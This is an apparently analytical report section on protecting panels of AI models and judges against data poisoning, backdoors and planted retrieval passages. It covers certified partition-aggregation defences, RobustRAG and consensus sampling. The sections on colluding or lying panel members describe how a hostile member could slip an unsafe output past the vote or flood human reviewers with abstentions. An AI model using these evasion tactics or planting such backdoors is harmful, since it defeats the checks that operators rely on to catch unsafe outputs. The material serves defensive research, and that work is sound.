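3. **Give the attacker enough attempts.** Maloyan's search tries 1,000 candidates, which takes 7,000 model calls against a panel of seven. The single judge should face at least 1,000 candidates too, and a second run could give the attacker 7,000 calls against it.
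4. **Spend the same amount on the single judge.** The money for six extra members could buy a larger model, filters or retraining against known attacks.
5. **Add a panel with less variety.** Seven models from one family, with similar individual resistance, would show how much of the gain comes from mixing and how much from voting.
6. **Report the outcomes separately.** False verdicts, abstentions and accuracy on normal inputs all matter, and an operator may weigh them differently.

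Some attackers can't run the search in step 2 because the panel hides its votes or limits queries, so the test should include one attacker who sees only the final decision and another who builds the input on public models. A panel might do well against these two and badly against someone with full access. It would still be useful if its members and votes can be kept private.

The sample also has to be large enough. Maloyan used 200 prompts per judge, enough to detect a difference of about 14 percentage points when success rates are near 50%. Distinguishing a 20% success rate from a 15% one would take about 900 prompts per system, or fewer if both systems face the same prompts and tend to fail on the same ones.

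## Does using separate data sources protect a panel?

Different architectures give little protection if every member learned from the same poisoned pages. Training the members on different data is the only kind of diversity that offers a provable guarantee. If no training example reaches more than one member, we can prove by simple counting how many poisoned examples a vote can withstand, whatever method the attacker uses.

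However, the guarantee covers only the stage of training at which the designers split the data. It also requires that the sources don't overlap, which buyers of commercial language models can't currently verify. Splitting the data also makes each member less accurate, because it learns from less.

### One poisoned example, one vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe the basic method (DPA), which they tested on image classifiers:

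1. Compute a number from the content of each training example, such as the sum of a picture's pixel values, and use it to assign the example to one of *k* parts.
2. Train one model on each part.
3. Let all *k* models vote on each new input, and give the answer with the most votes.

An example's content alone determines which part it goes into, so adding or removing one example changes only one part. The designers also fix the random settings and the order of training, so nothing else can alter a model. Adding or removing one example can therefore change at most one vote. The proof pessimistically assumes that a single poisoned example gives the attacker complete control of the model that learns from it.

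Suppose 50 models vote 32 to 12 for an answer, with the other six votes scattered. At worst, each poisoned example takes one vote from the leader and gives it to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. After nine poisoned examples the leader is still ahead, 23 to 21. Ten can produce a tie at 22 each, and the result then depends on the rule for breaking ties. In general, *r* poisoned examples can't change the result if

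2*r* < *n*₁ − *n*₂,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the votes for the leader and the runner-up. The largest such *r* is the certificate for that input. Even a unanimous vote can't give a certificate above *k*/2. An altered example counts as two changes, because the old version disappears from one part and the new one may land in another. Nine changes therefore cover nine planted examples but only four altered ones.

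If all 50 models instead train on the whole dataset, the vote may still be 32 to 12, but one poisoned example reaches every model. Under the counting argument, that example could change every vote, so the certificate is zero. A single example would rarely do that much damage, but the operator has no guarantee that it won't.

Wang and Feizi (2023) point out in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that the certificate extends to backdoors, provided that the trigger has no effect on models that weren't trained on poisoned data.

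Corrupting a real model usually takes more than one example. In the pretraining experiments described earlier, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, but 100 were not. If each of 50 parts had the same threshold and the attacker's documents were scattered at random, the attacker would need about 12,500 documents to put 250 in a typical part. An attacker who could steer documents into chosen parts would need about 6,500, enough to corrupt 26 parts, a majority. Wang and Feizi suggest assigning examples using a formula with randomly chosen weights, which makes such steering harder.

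### What splitting the data costs

The table shows Levine and Feizi's results on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column gives the number of training pictures an attacker can add or remove while half of the test pictures are still certain to get the right answer.

| Dataset and training pictures | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
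|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST, 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB, 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB, 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Models can learn to recognize digits from a few dozen examples, so the training data can be split into thousands of parts. On photographs, the certificate covers changes to about one training picture in 5,500. Splitting the data further weakens the certificate, because models that learn from too little data disagree with one another and the winning answer's lead shrinks.

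Wang and Feizi measured how much accuracy is lost by replacing a single model with a vote of models trained on separate data, using 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 categories. One model trained on all the pictures was right 52.5% of the time. A vote of three models, each trained on a third of the pictures, was right 35.9% of the time. Splitting the pictures among seven models lowered this to 26.0%, and splitting them among sixteen lowered it to 18.3%. Three models can guarantee an answer against at most one poisoned picture, so going from one model to three lowered accuracy by almost 17 points and added very little protection.

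The networks were narrower when there were more parts, but that explains little of the loss. A network half as wide, trained on all the pictures, still scored 50.7%. Voting recovered only part of the loss, raising accuracy from 10.9% for one of the sixteen models to 18.3% for all of them together. The narrower networks cut total training time from 5.3 hours to 2.9, but the sixteen models took 119 seconds to classify the test pictures instead of 15.

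From these results, Wang and Feizi derive a rule of thumb. The maximum number of parts is roughly the size of the dataset divided by the number of examples a model needs to do the task well. If a task takes 100,000 examples to learn and the designers have a million, they can split the data into about ten parts. DPA may not leave much room for improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on how much poisoning any learning method can tolerate. If the conjecture is right, DPA already comes within a constant factor of that limit when its members learn from their data as efficiently as possible.

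### Stronger guarantees from the same data

Several later methods improve the certificate without giving each member less data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) cuts the data into smaller pieces and places each piece in several overlapping training sets. A poisoned example then reaches several models, but the vote includes proportionally more models. DPA has to assume that every poisoned example reaches a model that votes for the leading answer. With overlapping sets, each example reaches a fixed group of models, and the attacker gains less if some of them already vote for another answer.

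On CIFAR-10, the share of pictures guaranteed to be classified correctly despite ten changes rose from 46.4% to 50.3%, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. The gain required 1,600 models instead of 50.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) makes use of votes that DPA wastes by having every model choose again between the top two answers from the first vote. In the 32 to 12 example, if the six scattered voters all prefer the leader, the second round is 38 to 12, and the lead can absorb twelve changed votes instead of nine. The certificate must also cover the first round, where an attacker might eliminate the leader or promote a different rival. Rezaei and colleagues report gains of up to 3 or 4 points in certified accuracy, and larger ones when they used extra computing to improve the members. In some cases the run-off beat overlapping training sets with about a thirtieth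 of the training computation.

Another approach is to measure how many wrong training labels it takes to change each model's vote. Suppose ten models agree unanimously, and each would need at least 40 wrong labels to change its vote. DPA assumes that five wrong labels could force a tie, but the attacker would need at least 200. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate these thresholds and add them up in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*. On CIFAR-10, splitting the training data into ten parts and using this method withstood up to 26.5% more changed labels than 1,000 parts did under DPA's count.

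That result would let designers give each member far more data. But it applies only to attackers who change the labels but not the pictures, and the exact calculation is for idealised networks of infinite width.

Levine and Feizi also studied attackers who can change only labels. Because the pictures themselves were trustworthy, every model could learn general visual features from all of them, and only the labels had to stay separate. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy from 44.5% to 89.0%, and for half of the test pictures, 392 wrong labels were guaranteed not to change the panel's answer. However, an attacker who could tamper with the shared pictures would affect every member of the panel.

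### Splitting a language model's fine-tuning data

The same trade-off appears with language models. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) split 50,000 examples of AI agents using software tools into 500 parts of 100 examples each. They fine-tuned a separate copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, on each part, and the copies voted on which tool to call.

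A language model writes one token at a time, and a change in one token affects all the later ones. Two replies can also mean the same thing in different words. Ghitu and Wicker therefore certify two properties. A reply is stable if poisoning can't change it at all, and valid if poisoning can't turn it into a particular harmful reply. Validity is usually easier to guarantee. In the 32 to 12 vote, ten poisoned examples might change the result, but an attacker who wants an answer with no votes needs sixteen just to tie the leader at 16 votes each.

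For half of the test requests, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to produce a different valid tool call. This is almost the maximum with 500 parts, so the copies must have been nearly unanimous. The certificate doesn't guarantee that the call was correct. The vote chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning, but this comparison doesn't measure how much accuracy was lost by splitting the data. Running the 500 copies one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per request, instead of 0.3 seconds for one model. Training only the last three layers made this about six times faster but lowered accuracy to 54% and the typical certificate to 163 examples.

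Ghitu and Wicker poisoned a tenth of a dataset of human preferences, then compared one model trained on all of it with a vote of 20 models trained on separate parts. The attack's highest success rate was 48.9% against the single model and 5.7% against the vote. No certificate covers this much poison, because a vote of 20 models can be guaranteed to withstand at most ten changes to the data. The vote probably helped because the attack worked less than half the time on individual models, so most of them usually voted against it. If so, a backdoor that worked on individual models nearly every time would have survived the vote.

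All the copies in these experiments start from the same pretrained model, and the certificates cover only the data used after pretraining. A backdoor in that base model could control all 500 votes. The base model also makes such fine splitting possible, because a model already trained on language can learn to choose tools from 100 examples. Splitting the pretraining data too would require much smaller models. By the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the text needed to train one model with 7 billion parameters would be enough for seven separate models with 1 billion parameters each.

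### Treating each supplier as a source

DPA's guarantee is measured in poisoned examples, but an attacker who supplies a whole dataset can poison all of it. A panel's guarantee can instead be measured in corrupt suppliers. If seven members each train on data from a different supplier and vote unanimously, three corrupt suppliers can't change the majority answer, however much of their data they poison.

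Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, use this idea to clean up a single model. They fine-tune one model on each supplier's dataset, combine the models' predictions to write new training answers, and train a fresh model on those answers. In the simplest version, the score of each possible next token *v* is

*s*(*v*) = min(*p*₁(*v*), *p*₂(*v*), …, *p*ₘ(*v*)),

where *p*ᵢ(*v*) is the probability that model *i* gives to the token. The software then rescales the scores to add up to 1. If one supplier's data raises a token's probability to 60% and another model still gives it 2%, its score is 2%.

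In one test, two datasets both taught the model to end its answers with a joke, and each also taught a different unwanted opening word. The final model kept the joke in 94.1% of 320 answers and never used either opening word. In a harder test, the datasets taught a language-understanding task, and up to three of the four models also learned to give bad medical advice. A version that keeps only changes that all the models agree on gave bad advice in 2.5–5.0% of answers and kept the language-understanding skill.

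When all four models must agree, one clean supplier can block bad content from the other three, but a single supplier who left out the joke can also remove it entirely. When Narang and colleagues required only three of the four models to agree, the joke survived even if one supplier left it out. In the medical test, however, the panel under this looser rule gave bad advice in 36 of 80 answers when three models had learned to give it, and in one of 80 when only one had.

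Narang and colleagues built the datasets themselves, and the four in the medical test contained the same examples of the useful task. They acknowledge that these controlled tests don't show that independently collected datasets differ enough. The method also requires the designers to know which supplier provided each example, and one attacker posing as several suppliers can defeat it.

### Answering from each document separately

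Systems that look up documents can apply the same principle without retraining anything. These systems normally put all the retrieved passages into one prompt, so one planted passage can influence the whole answer. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead have the model answer from each passage, or each small group of passages, separately. If the model answers from ten passages one at a time, one planted passage can corrupt only one of the ten answers.

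Written answers are harder to count than votes, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" should count as the same answer. Their system, RobustRAG, has two ways to combine the answers:

- It can extract the keywords from each answer, count each keyword once per answer, and ask the model for a final answer based only on the frequent ones.
- It can combine the probabilities that each group of passages gives for the next token. If it averages ten groups, one corrupt group can shift any token's average probability by at most 0.1.

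On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. For 38% of the questions, its answer was guaranteed to stay correct whatever the planted text contained. The evaluation mostly assumed one malicious passage among ten. RobustRAG cut the success rate of two known types of attack from over 90% to about 10%.

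Separating the sources did not reduce accuracy here, whereas splitting training data reduced it greatly. A single passage often contains the whole answer to a factual question. Accuracy would probably fall more on questions that require facts from several passages, since the model never sees all the passages together. The guarantee also requires useful passages to outnumber malicious ones, a condition that fails for an obscure subject that only two or three pages discuss.

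Three defences use the relationships between documents. *PRA-RAG* (2026) combines the retrieved passages in a way that limits how far planted ones can shift the overall meaning, and calculates that limit. It addresses false information but not planted instructions. *RAGSentinel* (2026) uses a separate model to represent each document as a list of numbers and removes the outliers. Its guarantee assumes that most documents are legitimate and that the attacker has no access to the separate model. *GuardRAG* (2026) removes duplicates, groups the remaining documents by meaning and discards suspicious groups.

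The last two treat agreement in nearly opposite ways. RAGSentinel treats the document that differs from the rest as the likely poison, while GuardRAG looks for planted documents that resemble one another too closely. Each can fail when the other's assumption holds. If an attacker plants most of the documents, RAGSentinel may flag an honest one as the outlier. If honest documents are very similar, GuardRAG may discard them as a coordinated attack, a risk its paper acknowledges. For example, ten news sites that reprint one press release can look, from the text alone, just like ten pages written by one attacker. GuardRAG also works poorly when there are too few planted documents to form a pattern.

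### How separate are separate sources?

Copying weakens the guarantee even when the people copying mean no harm. Levine and Feizi's method sends exact copies of an example to the same part of the training data, but a copy with a different headline or banner can go to a different part. The proof counts each copy as a separate poisoned example, even though the attacker may have written only one page. The table uses the earlier vote of 32 to 12 among 50 models.

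| Parts reached by each poisoned page | Poisoned pages the vote is certain to withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 |
| 10 or more | 0 |

If other sites copy each poisoned page often enough that copies land in five parts, two pages can change ten votes and force a tie. Removing near-copies before the split would help, and so would assigning all the text from one original publisher to the same part.

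Datasets with different names can also overlap because their developers share a web crawl, a filter or a teacher model. A shared filter can make this worse by removing honest pages that contradict a planted one. Splitting the training data into 50 parts doesn't help if it all comes from a poisoned teacher, because every part will be poisoned.

When a panel is made up of commercial models, no one splits the training data between them. Each developer wants as much good text as possible, so they all have reason to collect the same popular sites. The models avoid the accuracy loss that comes with splitting, but the panel also lacks the guarantee that splitting provides.

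### What provenance records and disclosure can show

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. This requirement took effect in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. In the European Commission's template, developers name the large public datasets they used, list the web domains that supplied the most text (generally the top 10% of those they scraped), and answer questions about synthetic data.

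If two developers name the same crawl in such summaries, an operator knows that the two members share a source. Naming different datasets doesn't prove that the sources are separate, because both datasets may derive from one crawl. An attacker's pages may also sit on small sites outside the top 10%, and 250 documents would be far too few to make a domain stand out. A list of domains also doesn't show which pages a developer kept or when it copied them, so an operator can't use it to tell whether two models were trained on the same tampered version of a page.

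A stronger check would need a record of each document's original publisher, its collection date, the filters it passed and, for synthetic text, the model that wrote it. Developers could compare digital fingerprints of their documents without revealing the text. The fingerprints would also have to match near-copies, because changing a single character completely changes an ordinary fingerprint.

Even complete records of where each document came from wouldn't show who was behind it, so an attacker who registers ten websites would appear as ten different origins. This is harder to do when data comes from known suppliers under contract instead of the open web, but somebody still has to check whether the suppliers bought their data from the same place.

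An operator without access to any records could use the planted-phrase test suggested earlier to look for overlap in the models' behaviour. If two members complete the phrase correctly with their search tools off, both probably trained on text from the site that published it. If a model fails to complete it, that is much weaker evidence that the model didn't train on the site's text, because a model can train on a page without memorising it.

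Operators have more control over data they add themselves. They can fine-tune each member on data from a different supplier and give each its own set of documents to consult. This can prevent one corrupt supplier or planted page from reaching a majority, but it doesn't protect against poison already in the models they bought.

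## Can a better rule for combining answers contain the damage?

An operator who has unknowingly bought a poisoned model can still limit its influence on the panel's output. One aggregation rule, consensus sampling, provably contains a corrupt minority if enough members are sound on the given input and the panel is allowed to abstain. A later rule that never abstains loses much of this protection.

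### Why an average lets one bad member through

Votes are easy to count when models choose from a short list. But two models that write a program or a long reply will almost never produce identical text, so there may be no majority. A rule can instead combine the probabilities that the models give to each answer. A language model gives a probability to every token it might write next, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

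Suppose three members can produce outputs A, B and U, where U is unsafe. Member 3 is corrupt and always produces U.

| | A | B | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Member 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Member 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Median | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Median, rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 |

Using the mean is the same as picking a member at random and giving its answer, so U comes out a third of the time. The median resists a corrupt minority, which can move it only between the lowest and highest values that the sound members give.

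Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) prove in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* that the median's chance of producing an unsafe output is at most the sum of the sound members' own chances of producing one, divided by their overlap. To calculate the overlap, they take the lowest probability that any sound member gives each output and add these up. For members 1 and 2, the overlap is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. If each of them produced U 1% of the time, the limit would be 0.02 / 0.9, or about 2.2%.

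The median is hard to use in practice because nobody knows an efficient way to draw an answer from the rescaled median when there are astronomically many possible texts. It also works only if most of the models are sound.

### How consensus sampling works

Kalai and colleagues' solution adapts a method for copyright protection. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, split the training data so that each copyrighted work reaches only one of two models, then favour outputs that both models could have produced. Consensus sampling extends this to panels with hostile members. The operator chooses two numbers: *s*, the number of the *k* members assumed to be safe, and *R*, the number of attempts. The procedure is:

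1. Pick a member at random and draw a candidate answer from it.
2. Find the probability that each of the *k* members gives to this candidate.
3. Accept the candidate with probability (mean of the *s* lowest probabilities) / (mean of all *k* probabilities).
4. If the candidate fails, start again. After *R* failures, abstain.

An answer that only a few members would ever give has very low probabilities among its *s* lowest, so the procedure nearly always rejects it. With *s* = 2 in the example, A's two lowest probabilities average 0.25 and all three average 0.37, so the panel accepts A 68% of the time when a member proposes it. The acceptance rate is 67% for B and zero for U.

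Let *Z* be the sum, over all outputs, of the mean of each output's *s* lowest probabilities. *Z* is the chance that a single round produces an answer, so the panel abstains after *R* rounds with probability (1 − *Z*)^*R*. Here *Z* = 0.25 + 0.20 + 0 = 0.45. With *R* = 5, the panel abstains with probability 0.55⁵, or about 5%, and it never produces U.

The main theorem is that, for any set of unsafe outputs,

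P(unsafe output) ≤ *R* × (average risk of the *s* safest members).

The proof starts from the chance of drawing a candidate, which is the mean of the probabilities all *k* members assign to it. This mean cancels the denominator in step 3, so each round produces a given output with a probability equal to the mean of the *s* lowest probabilities members assign to it. That can't exceed the average over any *s* members, including the safest ones, and running *R* rounds multiplies the probability by at most *R*. The bound doesn't require anyone to know which members are safe or to define "unsafe".

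Kalai and colleagues also prove that, for a given panel, any other rule either abstains more often than this one or allows a larger multiple of the safe members' risk in the worst case.

### When poisoning reaches a second member

Now suppose poisoned data changes member 2's probabilities to 0.05 for A, 0.05 for B and 0.9 for U. The means of the two lowest values become 0.025, 0.025 and 0.45, so *Z* is 0.5 and U makes up 90% of the accepted answers. The panel abstains only 3% of the time and produces U 87% of the time.

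The theorem still holds, but its bound no longer rules anything out. The two safest members now have risks of 0 and 0.9, which average 0.45. The bound is five times that average, or 2.25, and no probability can exceed 1 anyway. The operator's mistake was assuming that two of the three members were safe.

Setting *s* = 1 would have kept U out, since member 1 never produces it. But the rule would then use only the lowest probability that any member gives each output, so any single member could make the panel abstain. In the example, every output gets zero from some member, so the panel would always abstain, even before the poisoning.

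Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks. To defeat it with a backdoor, an attacker has to plant the same trigger in more than *k* − *s* members, the same count as for poisoned sources. A jailbreak that works on most models also raises the risk of the *s* safest members, and then no rule that relies on agreement can distinguish the unsafe answer from a good one.

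### The rule needs honest probabilities

The operator must be able to calculate the probability that each member assigns to another member's answer. This is possible with open models, but many commercial services return probabilities for only the few most likely next tokens, or none at all. Narang and colleagues tried their lowest-probability rule on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and Kimi K2.6, using two differently instructed versions of each model. The two versions' truncated lists frequently shared no tokens, so the rule often had to abstain.

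The theorem also assumes that these probabilities describe how the member really behaves, so its guarantee covers a member with corrupted weights but not one that can lie about its probabilities. A compromised member that runs on someone else's computer could propose U every time and report that it gives U a probability of zero. Suppose members 1 and 2 each give U one chance in a billion. When member 3 proposes U, the two lowest reported values are zero and one in a billion, and the ratio in step 3 is 0.75. If member 3 also reports zero for A and B, the panel produces U about 36% of the time, although the theorem's limit for honest reports is five in a billion. An operator can prevent this by running the models and calculating the probabilities directly.

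### Sound models may not overlap enough

Two sound models can agree on the substance of an answer and still give its exact wording very different probabilities. If one model gives each of 100 tokens 1.1 times the probability that the other does, it gives the whole text almost 14,000 times the probability. In practice, these differences partly cancel out, but Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little, and that Vyas found this in experiments on models trained by identical methods.

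Models' answers overlap more when they are short and constrained. On a yes-or-no question, two models that agree on the verdict give the same output. For longer outputs, Kalai and colleagues suggest steering the members towards a common distribution, perhaps that of a small trusted model that receives hints from larger ones, but they leave this mostly to future work. Steering would also reduce the differences between members, which might make it easier for one attack to affect them all.

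Their own experiments avoid the overlap problem. In one, the image model Janus-Pro-7B drew pictures from 30 prompts. Two members sampled from it normally, while the third invisibly embedded a fictitious credit card number in each picture. Picking a member at random would release a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling with *s* = 2 never released one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four.

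The experiment used only 30 prompts, so the true rate of unsafe pictures could still be as high as 12%. More importantly, the two honest members were the same model, so they overlapped completely. Kalai and colleagues describe the experiment as a sanity check. They also simulated the rule on strings of 64 random bits, where it suppressed long hidden messages more strongly than short ones. A one-bit message is hard to detect because it appears by chance in half of all honest outputs.

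Narang and colleagues independently tested consensus sampling on language models, running up to 20 rounds with the four-member panels from their medical test. The panels answered open medical questions and also did a constrained task, identifying what a user's request was for.

| Members trained on bad advice | *s* | Medical questions answered, of 80 | Bad medical answers | Constrained tasks answered, of 360 |
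|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 326 |
| 2 of 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 321 |
| 3 of 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 325 |
| 1 of 4 | 3 | 78 | 1 | 360 |

With *s* = 1, the panels avoided bad advice by hardly ever answering a medical question, but they still completed about 90% of the constrained tasks. With *s* = 3 and one bad member, the panel answered nearly everything and gave one bad answer. That setting was safe only because the other three members were sound, which an operator wouldn't normally know. All four members shared a base model and most of their training data, so a panel of models from different companies would probably overlap less and abstain more.

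### Reliable Consensus Sampling removes abstention

In December 2025, a preprint from the Beijing Institute of Technology, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), criticised consensus sampling on two grounds. It abstains too often to be useful for ordinary work such as mathematics or programming, and hostile members can weaken it by colluding. The paper's alternative, Reliable Consensus Sampling, always gives an answer. It runs the same *R* rounds but keeps a record of the rejected candidates. If every round fails, it enters a "trace phase":

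1. Shortlist the rejected candidates that had the highest acceptance probabilities, up to *s* of them.
2. For each one, add up the *k* − *s* highest probabilities that any members gave it.
3. Return the candidate with the largest total.

Under the original rule, colluding members can block a good answer by giving it almost no probability. Step 2 prevents this by ignoring low values. But the sum has only *k* − *s* values, and the operator assumes that *k* − *s* members may be hostile, so those members can supply every value in it.

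In the original worked example, the panel reaches the trace phase about 5% of the time. U makes the shortlist in 35% to 59% of these cases, depending on whether repeated candidates count once or several times. Whenever it does, it wins, because member 3 gives U a probability of 1, which is higher than any member gives A or B. Reliable Consensus Sampling therefore produces U about 2–3% of the time, while the original rule never does.

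The paper reports simulations of both rules. The safe members' probabilities were based on three Qwen models, and the unsafe members' probabilities were altered versions of these. The "safe rate", the share of runs in which the final answer came from a safe member, averaged 77% for the new rule and 13% for the original. This rate counts an abstention as a failure, so the table shows the share of unsafe answers separately, calculated by subtracting the reported safe and abstention rates from 100%.

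| Unsafe members | Original: safe source | Original: abstained | Original: unsafe source | New rule: safe source | New rule: unsafe source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minority | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% | 82.9% | 17.1% |
| Half | 15.8% | 72.5% | 11.7% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| Colluding | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% | 67.9% | 32.1% |

When unsafe members were a minority or colluded, the new rule released about twice as many of their answers as the original rule did. But when unsafe members colluded, more than 90% of the answers the original rule did release came from them. Which rule did better depends on how much worse a bad answer is than no answer.

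The safe rate is also a poor measure of safety, because it depends on which member wrote an answer, not on whether the answer was harmful. If a panel had three identical members and the researchers labelled one of them unsafe, the safe rate would be 67% even though every member gave the same answers. Neither rule could raise that rate, and raising it would not make the answers any safer.

### Does the new proof hold?

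The paper's bound on the chance of an unsafe output is

*R* × (average risk of the *s* safest members) + (1 − *Z*)^*R* × ρ,

where ρ is the chance that the trace phase returns something unsafe. The paper calls the added term negligible, reasoning that *Z* is above zero and *R* can grow. That is true in the limit, if *Z* stays fixed, but a real panel has a particular *Z* and a particular *R*. The factor (1 − *Z*)^*R* is roughly e^(−*ZR*), so it is small only when *Z* × *R* is well above 1.

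With *Z* = 0.45 and five rounds it is 5%, but with *Z* = 0.01 it is 95%. Raising *R* to 500 would bring it below 1%, but *R* also multiplies the rest of the bound, so if the safest members' average risk were 0.1%, 500 rounds would allow a risk of 50%. The paper's safety property also limits *R* to the number of members, so a panel of nine could not use 500 rounds.

The paper's results show that the factor can be large. The new rule enters its trace phase exactly as often as the original rule abstains, with probability (1 − *Z*)^*R*. In the simulations, this happened in 72% to 83% of runs. The proof puts no useful limit on ρ, so it didn't rule out a large additional risk in these tests.

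Changing the trace phase can't fully solve this, as Kalai and colleagues' optimality result shows. Any rule that always answers must give some output a probability at least 1/*Z* times the average given by some group of *s* members. When *Z* is 0.01, that factor is 100.

The paper proposes two variants. In one, the panel flips a coin after *R* failures to decide whether to abstain or enter the trace phase, which halves the abstentions and the added risk. In the other, a feedback step excludes members that gave high probability to answers later judged unsafe. In simulations, about 90% of the members it flagged were unsafe. But the feedback step requires someone to recognise the unsafe answers first, and consensus sampling was meant for harms that inspection may miss.

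### Does collusion break the original bound?

The original theorem still holds under the collusion attack. The paper shows that hostile members can make an unsafe candidate more likely to pass step 3 than a safe one. The theorem limits a different quantity, the overall chance that the panel releases something unsafe, and that limit holds whatever probabilities the hostile members choose.

Suppose members 1 and 2 each produce U 1% of the time, taking the extra probability from B. If member 3 behaves like them, the panel produces U about 1% of the time and almost never abstains. If member 3 instead always produces U, the panel produces U 2.1% of the time, which is below the 5% bound for five rounds, and abstains 4.8% of the time. Collusion can therefore raise both the risk and the abstention rate, but it can't push the risk past the bound while *s* members remain safe.

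### When the attacker wants the panel to stop

A hostile minority has much more power over abstention, but Kalai and colleagues prove that this power is also limited when a majority of the panel is sound. For a panel of three with *s* = 2, *Z* is at least half the overlap between the two sound members. The table shows the worst that one hostile member can do and how many more rounds are needed to compensate.

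| Overlap of the two sound members | Abstention with 5 rounds | Rounds needed to abstain under 5% of the time | Limit on risk with that many rounds, if the sound members' average risk is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 59% | 29 | 2.9% |
| 0.02 | 95% | 299 | 30% |

Suppose a company sends 10,000 payment requests a day to a panel with an overlap of 0.2, and its staff review each abstention. A hostile member could send the staff 5,900 cases a day. At ten minutes each, that is almost 1,000 hours of work. The attacker may want some of the resulting delays, and tired reviewers may start to approve cases without reading them.

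Abstention also does nothing about a false consensus, because there is no disagreement to detect. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) tests rules that send doubtful cases to review after three models have debated. It notes that requiring two of the three to agree catches none of the cases in which all three agree. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), panels of medical models were unanimous in the first round on 59% of exam questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On expert-level questions, the error rate was 79.0%.

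*Unanimously Wrong* proposes abstaining according to how a consensus forms. When the researchers presented counter-evidence, panels abandoned a wrong consensus 14.0–26.5% of the time and a correct one only 3.3–5.5%. This difference helps separate honest mistakes from correct answers, but most wrong consensuses survived the challenge. An attacker could also build an input whose effect persists despite the counter-evidence.

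What happens after an abstention is part of the defence, so the fallback has to meet several conditions:

- It must not approve the request by default.
- It should not rely on the same models, data or software as the panel. When fine-tuned members disagree about a change, one of Narang and colleagues' rules returns to the base model's probabilities, so a backdoor in that model would be in the fallback as well as in every member.
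- It needs enough capacity for the abstention rate under attack, which may be many times the ordinary rate.
- It should limit retries. Running a five-round panel again four times after it abstains amounts to using 25 rounds, which raises the limit on risk fivefold.
- It needs a safe state for cases that nobody can review in time. A bank can hold a payment and a software team can keep the previous version, but a hospital can't leave an urgent patient waiting, so a clinician has to be available to decide without the panel.
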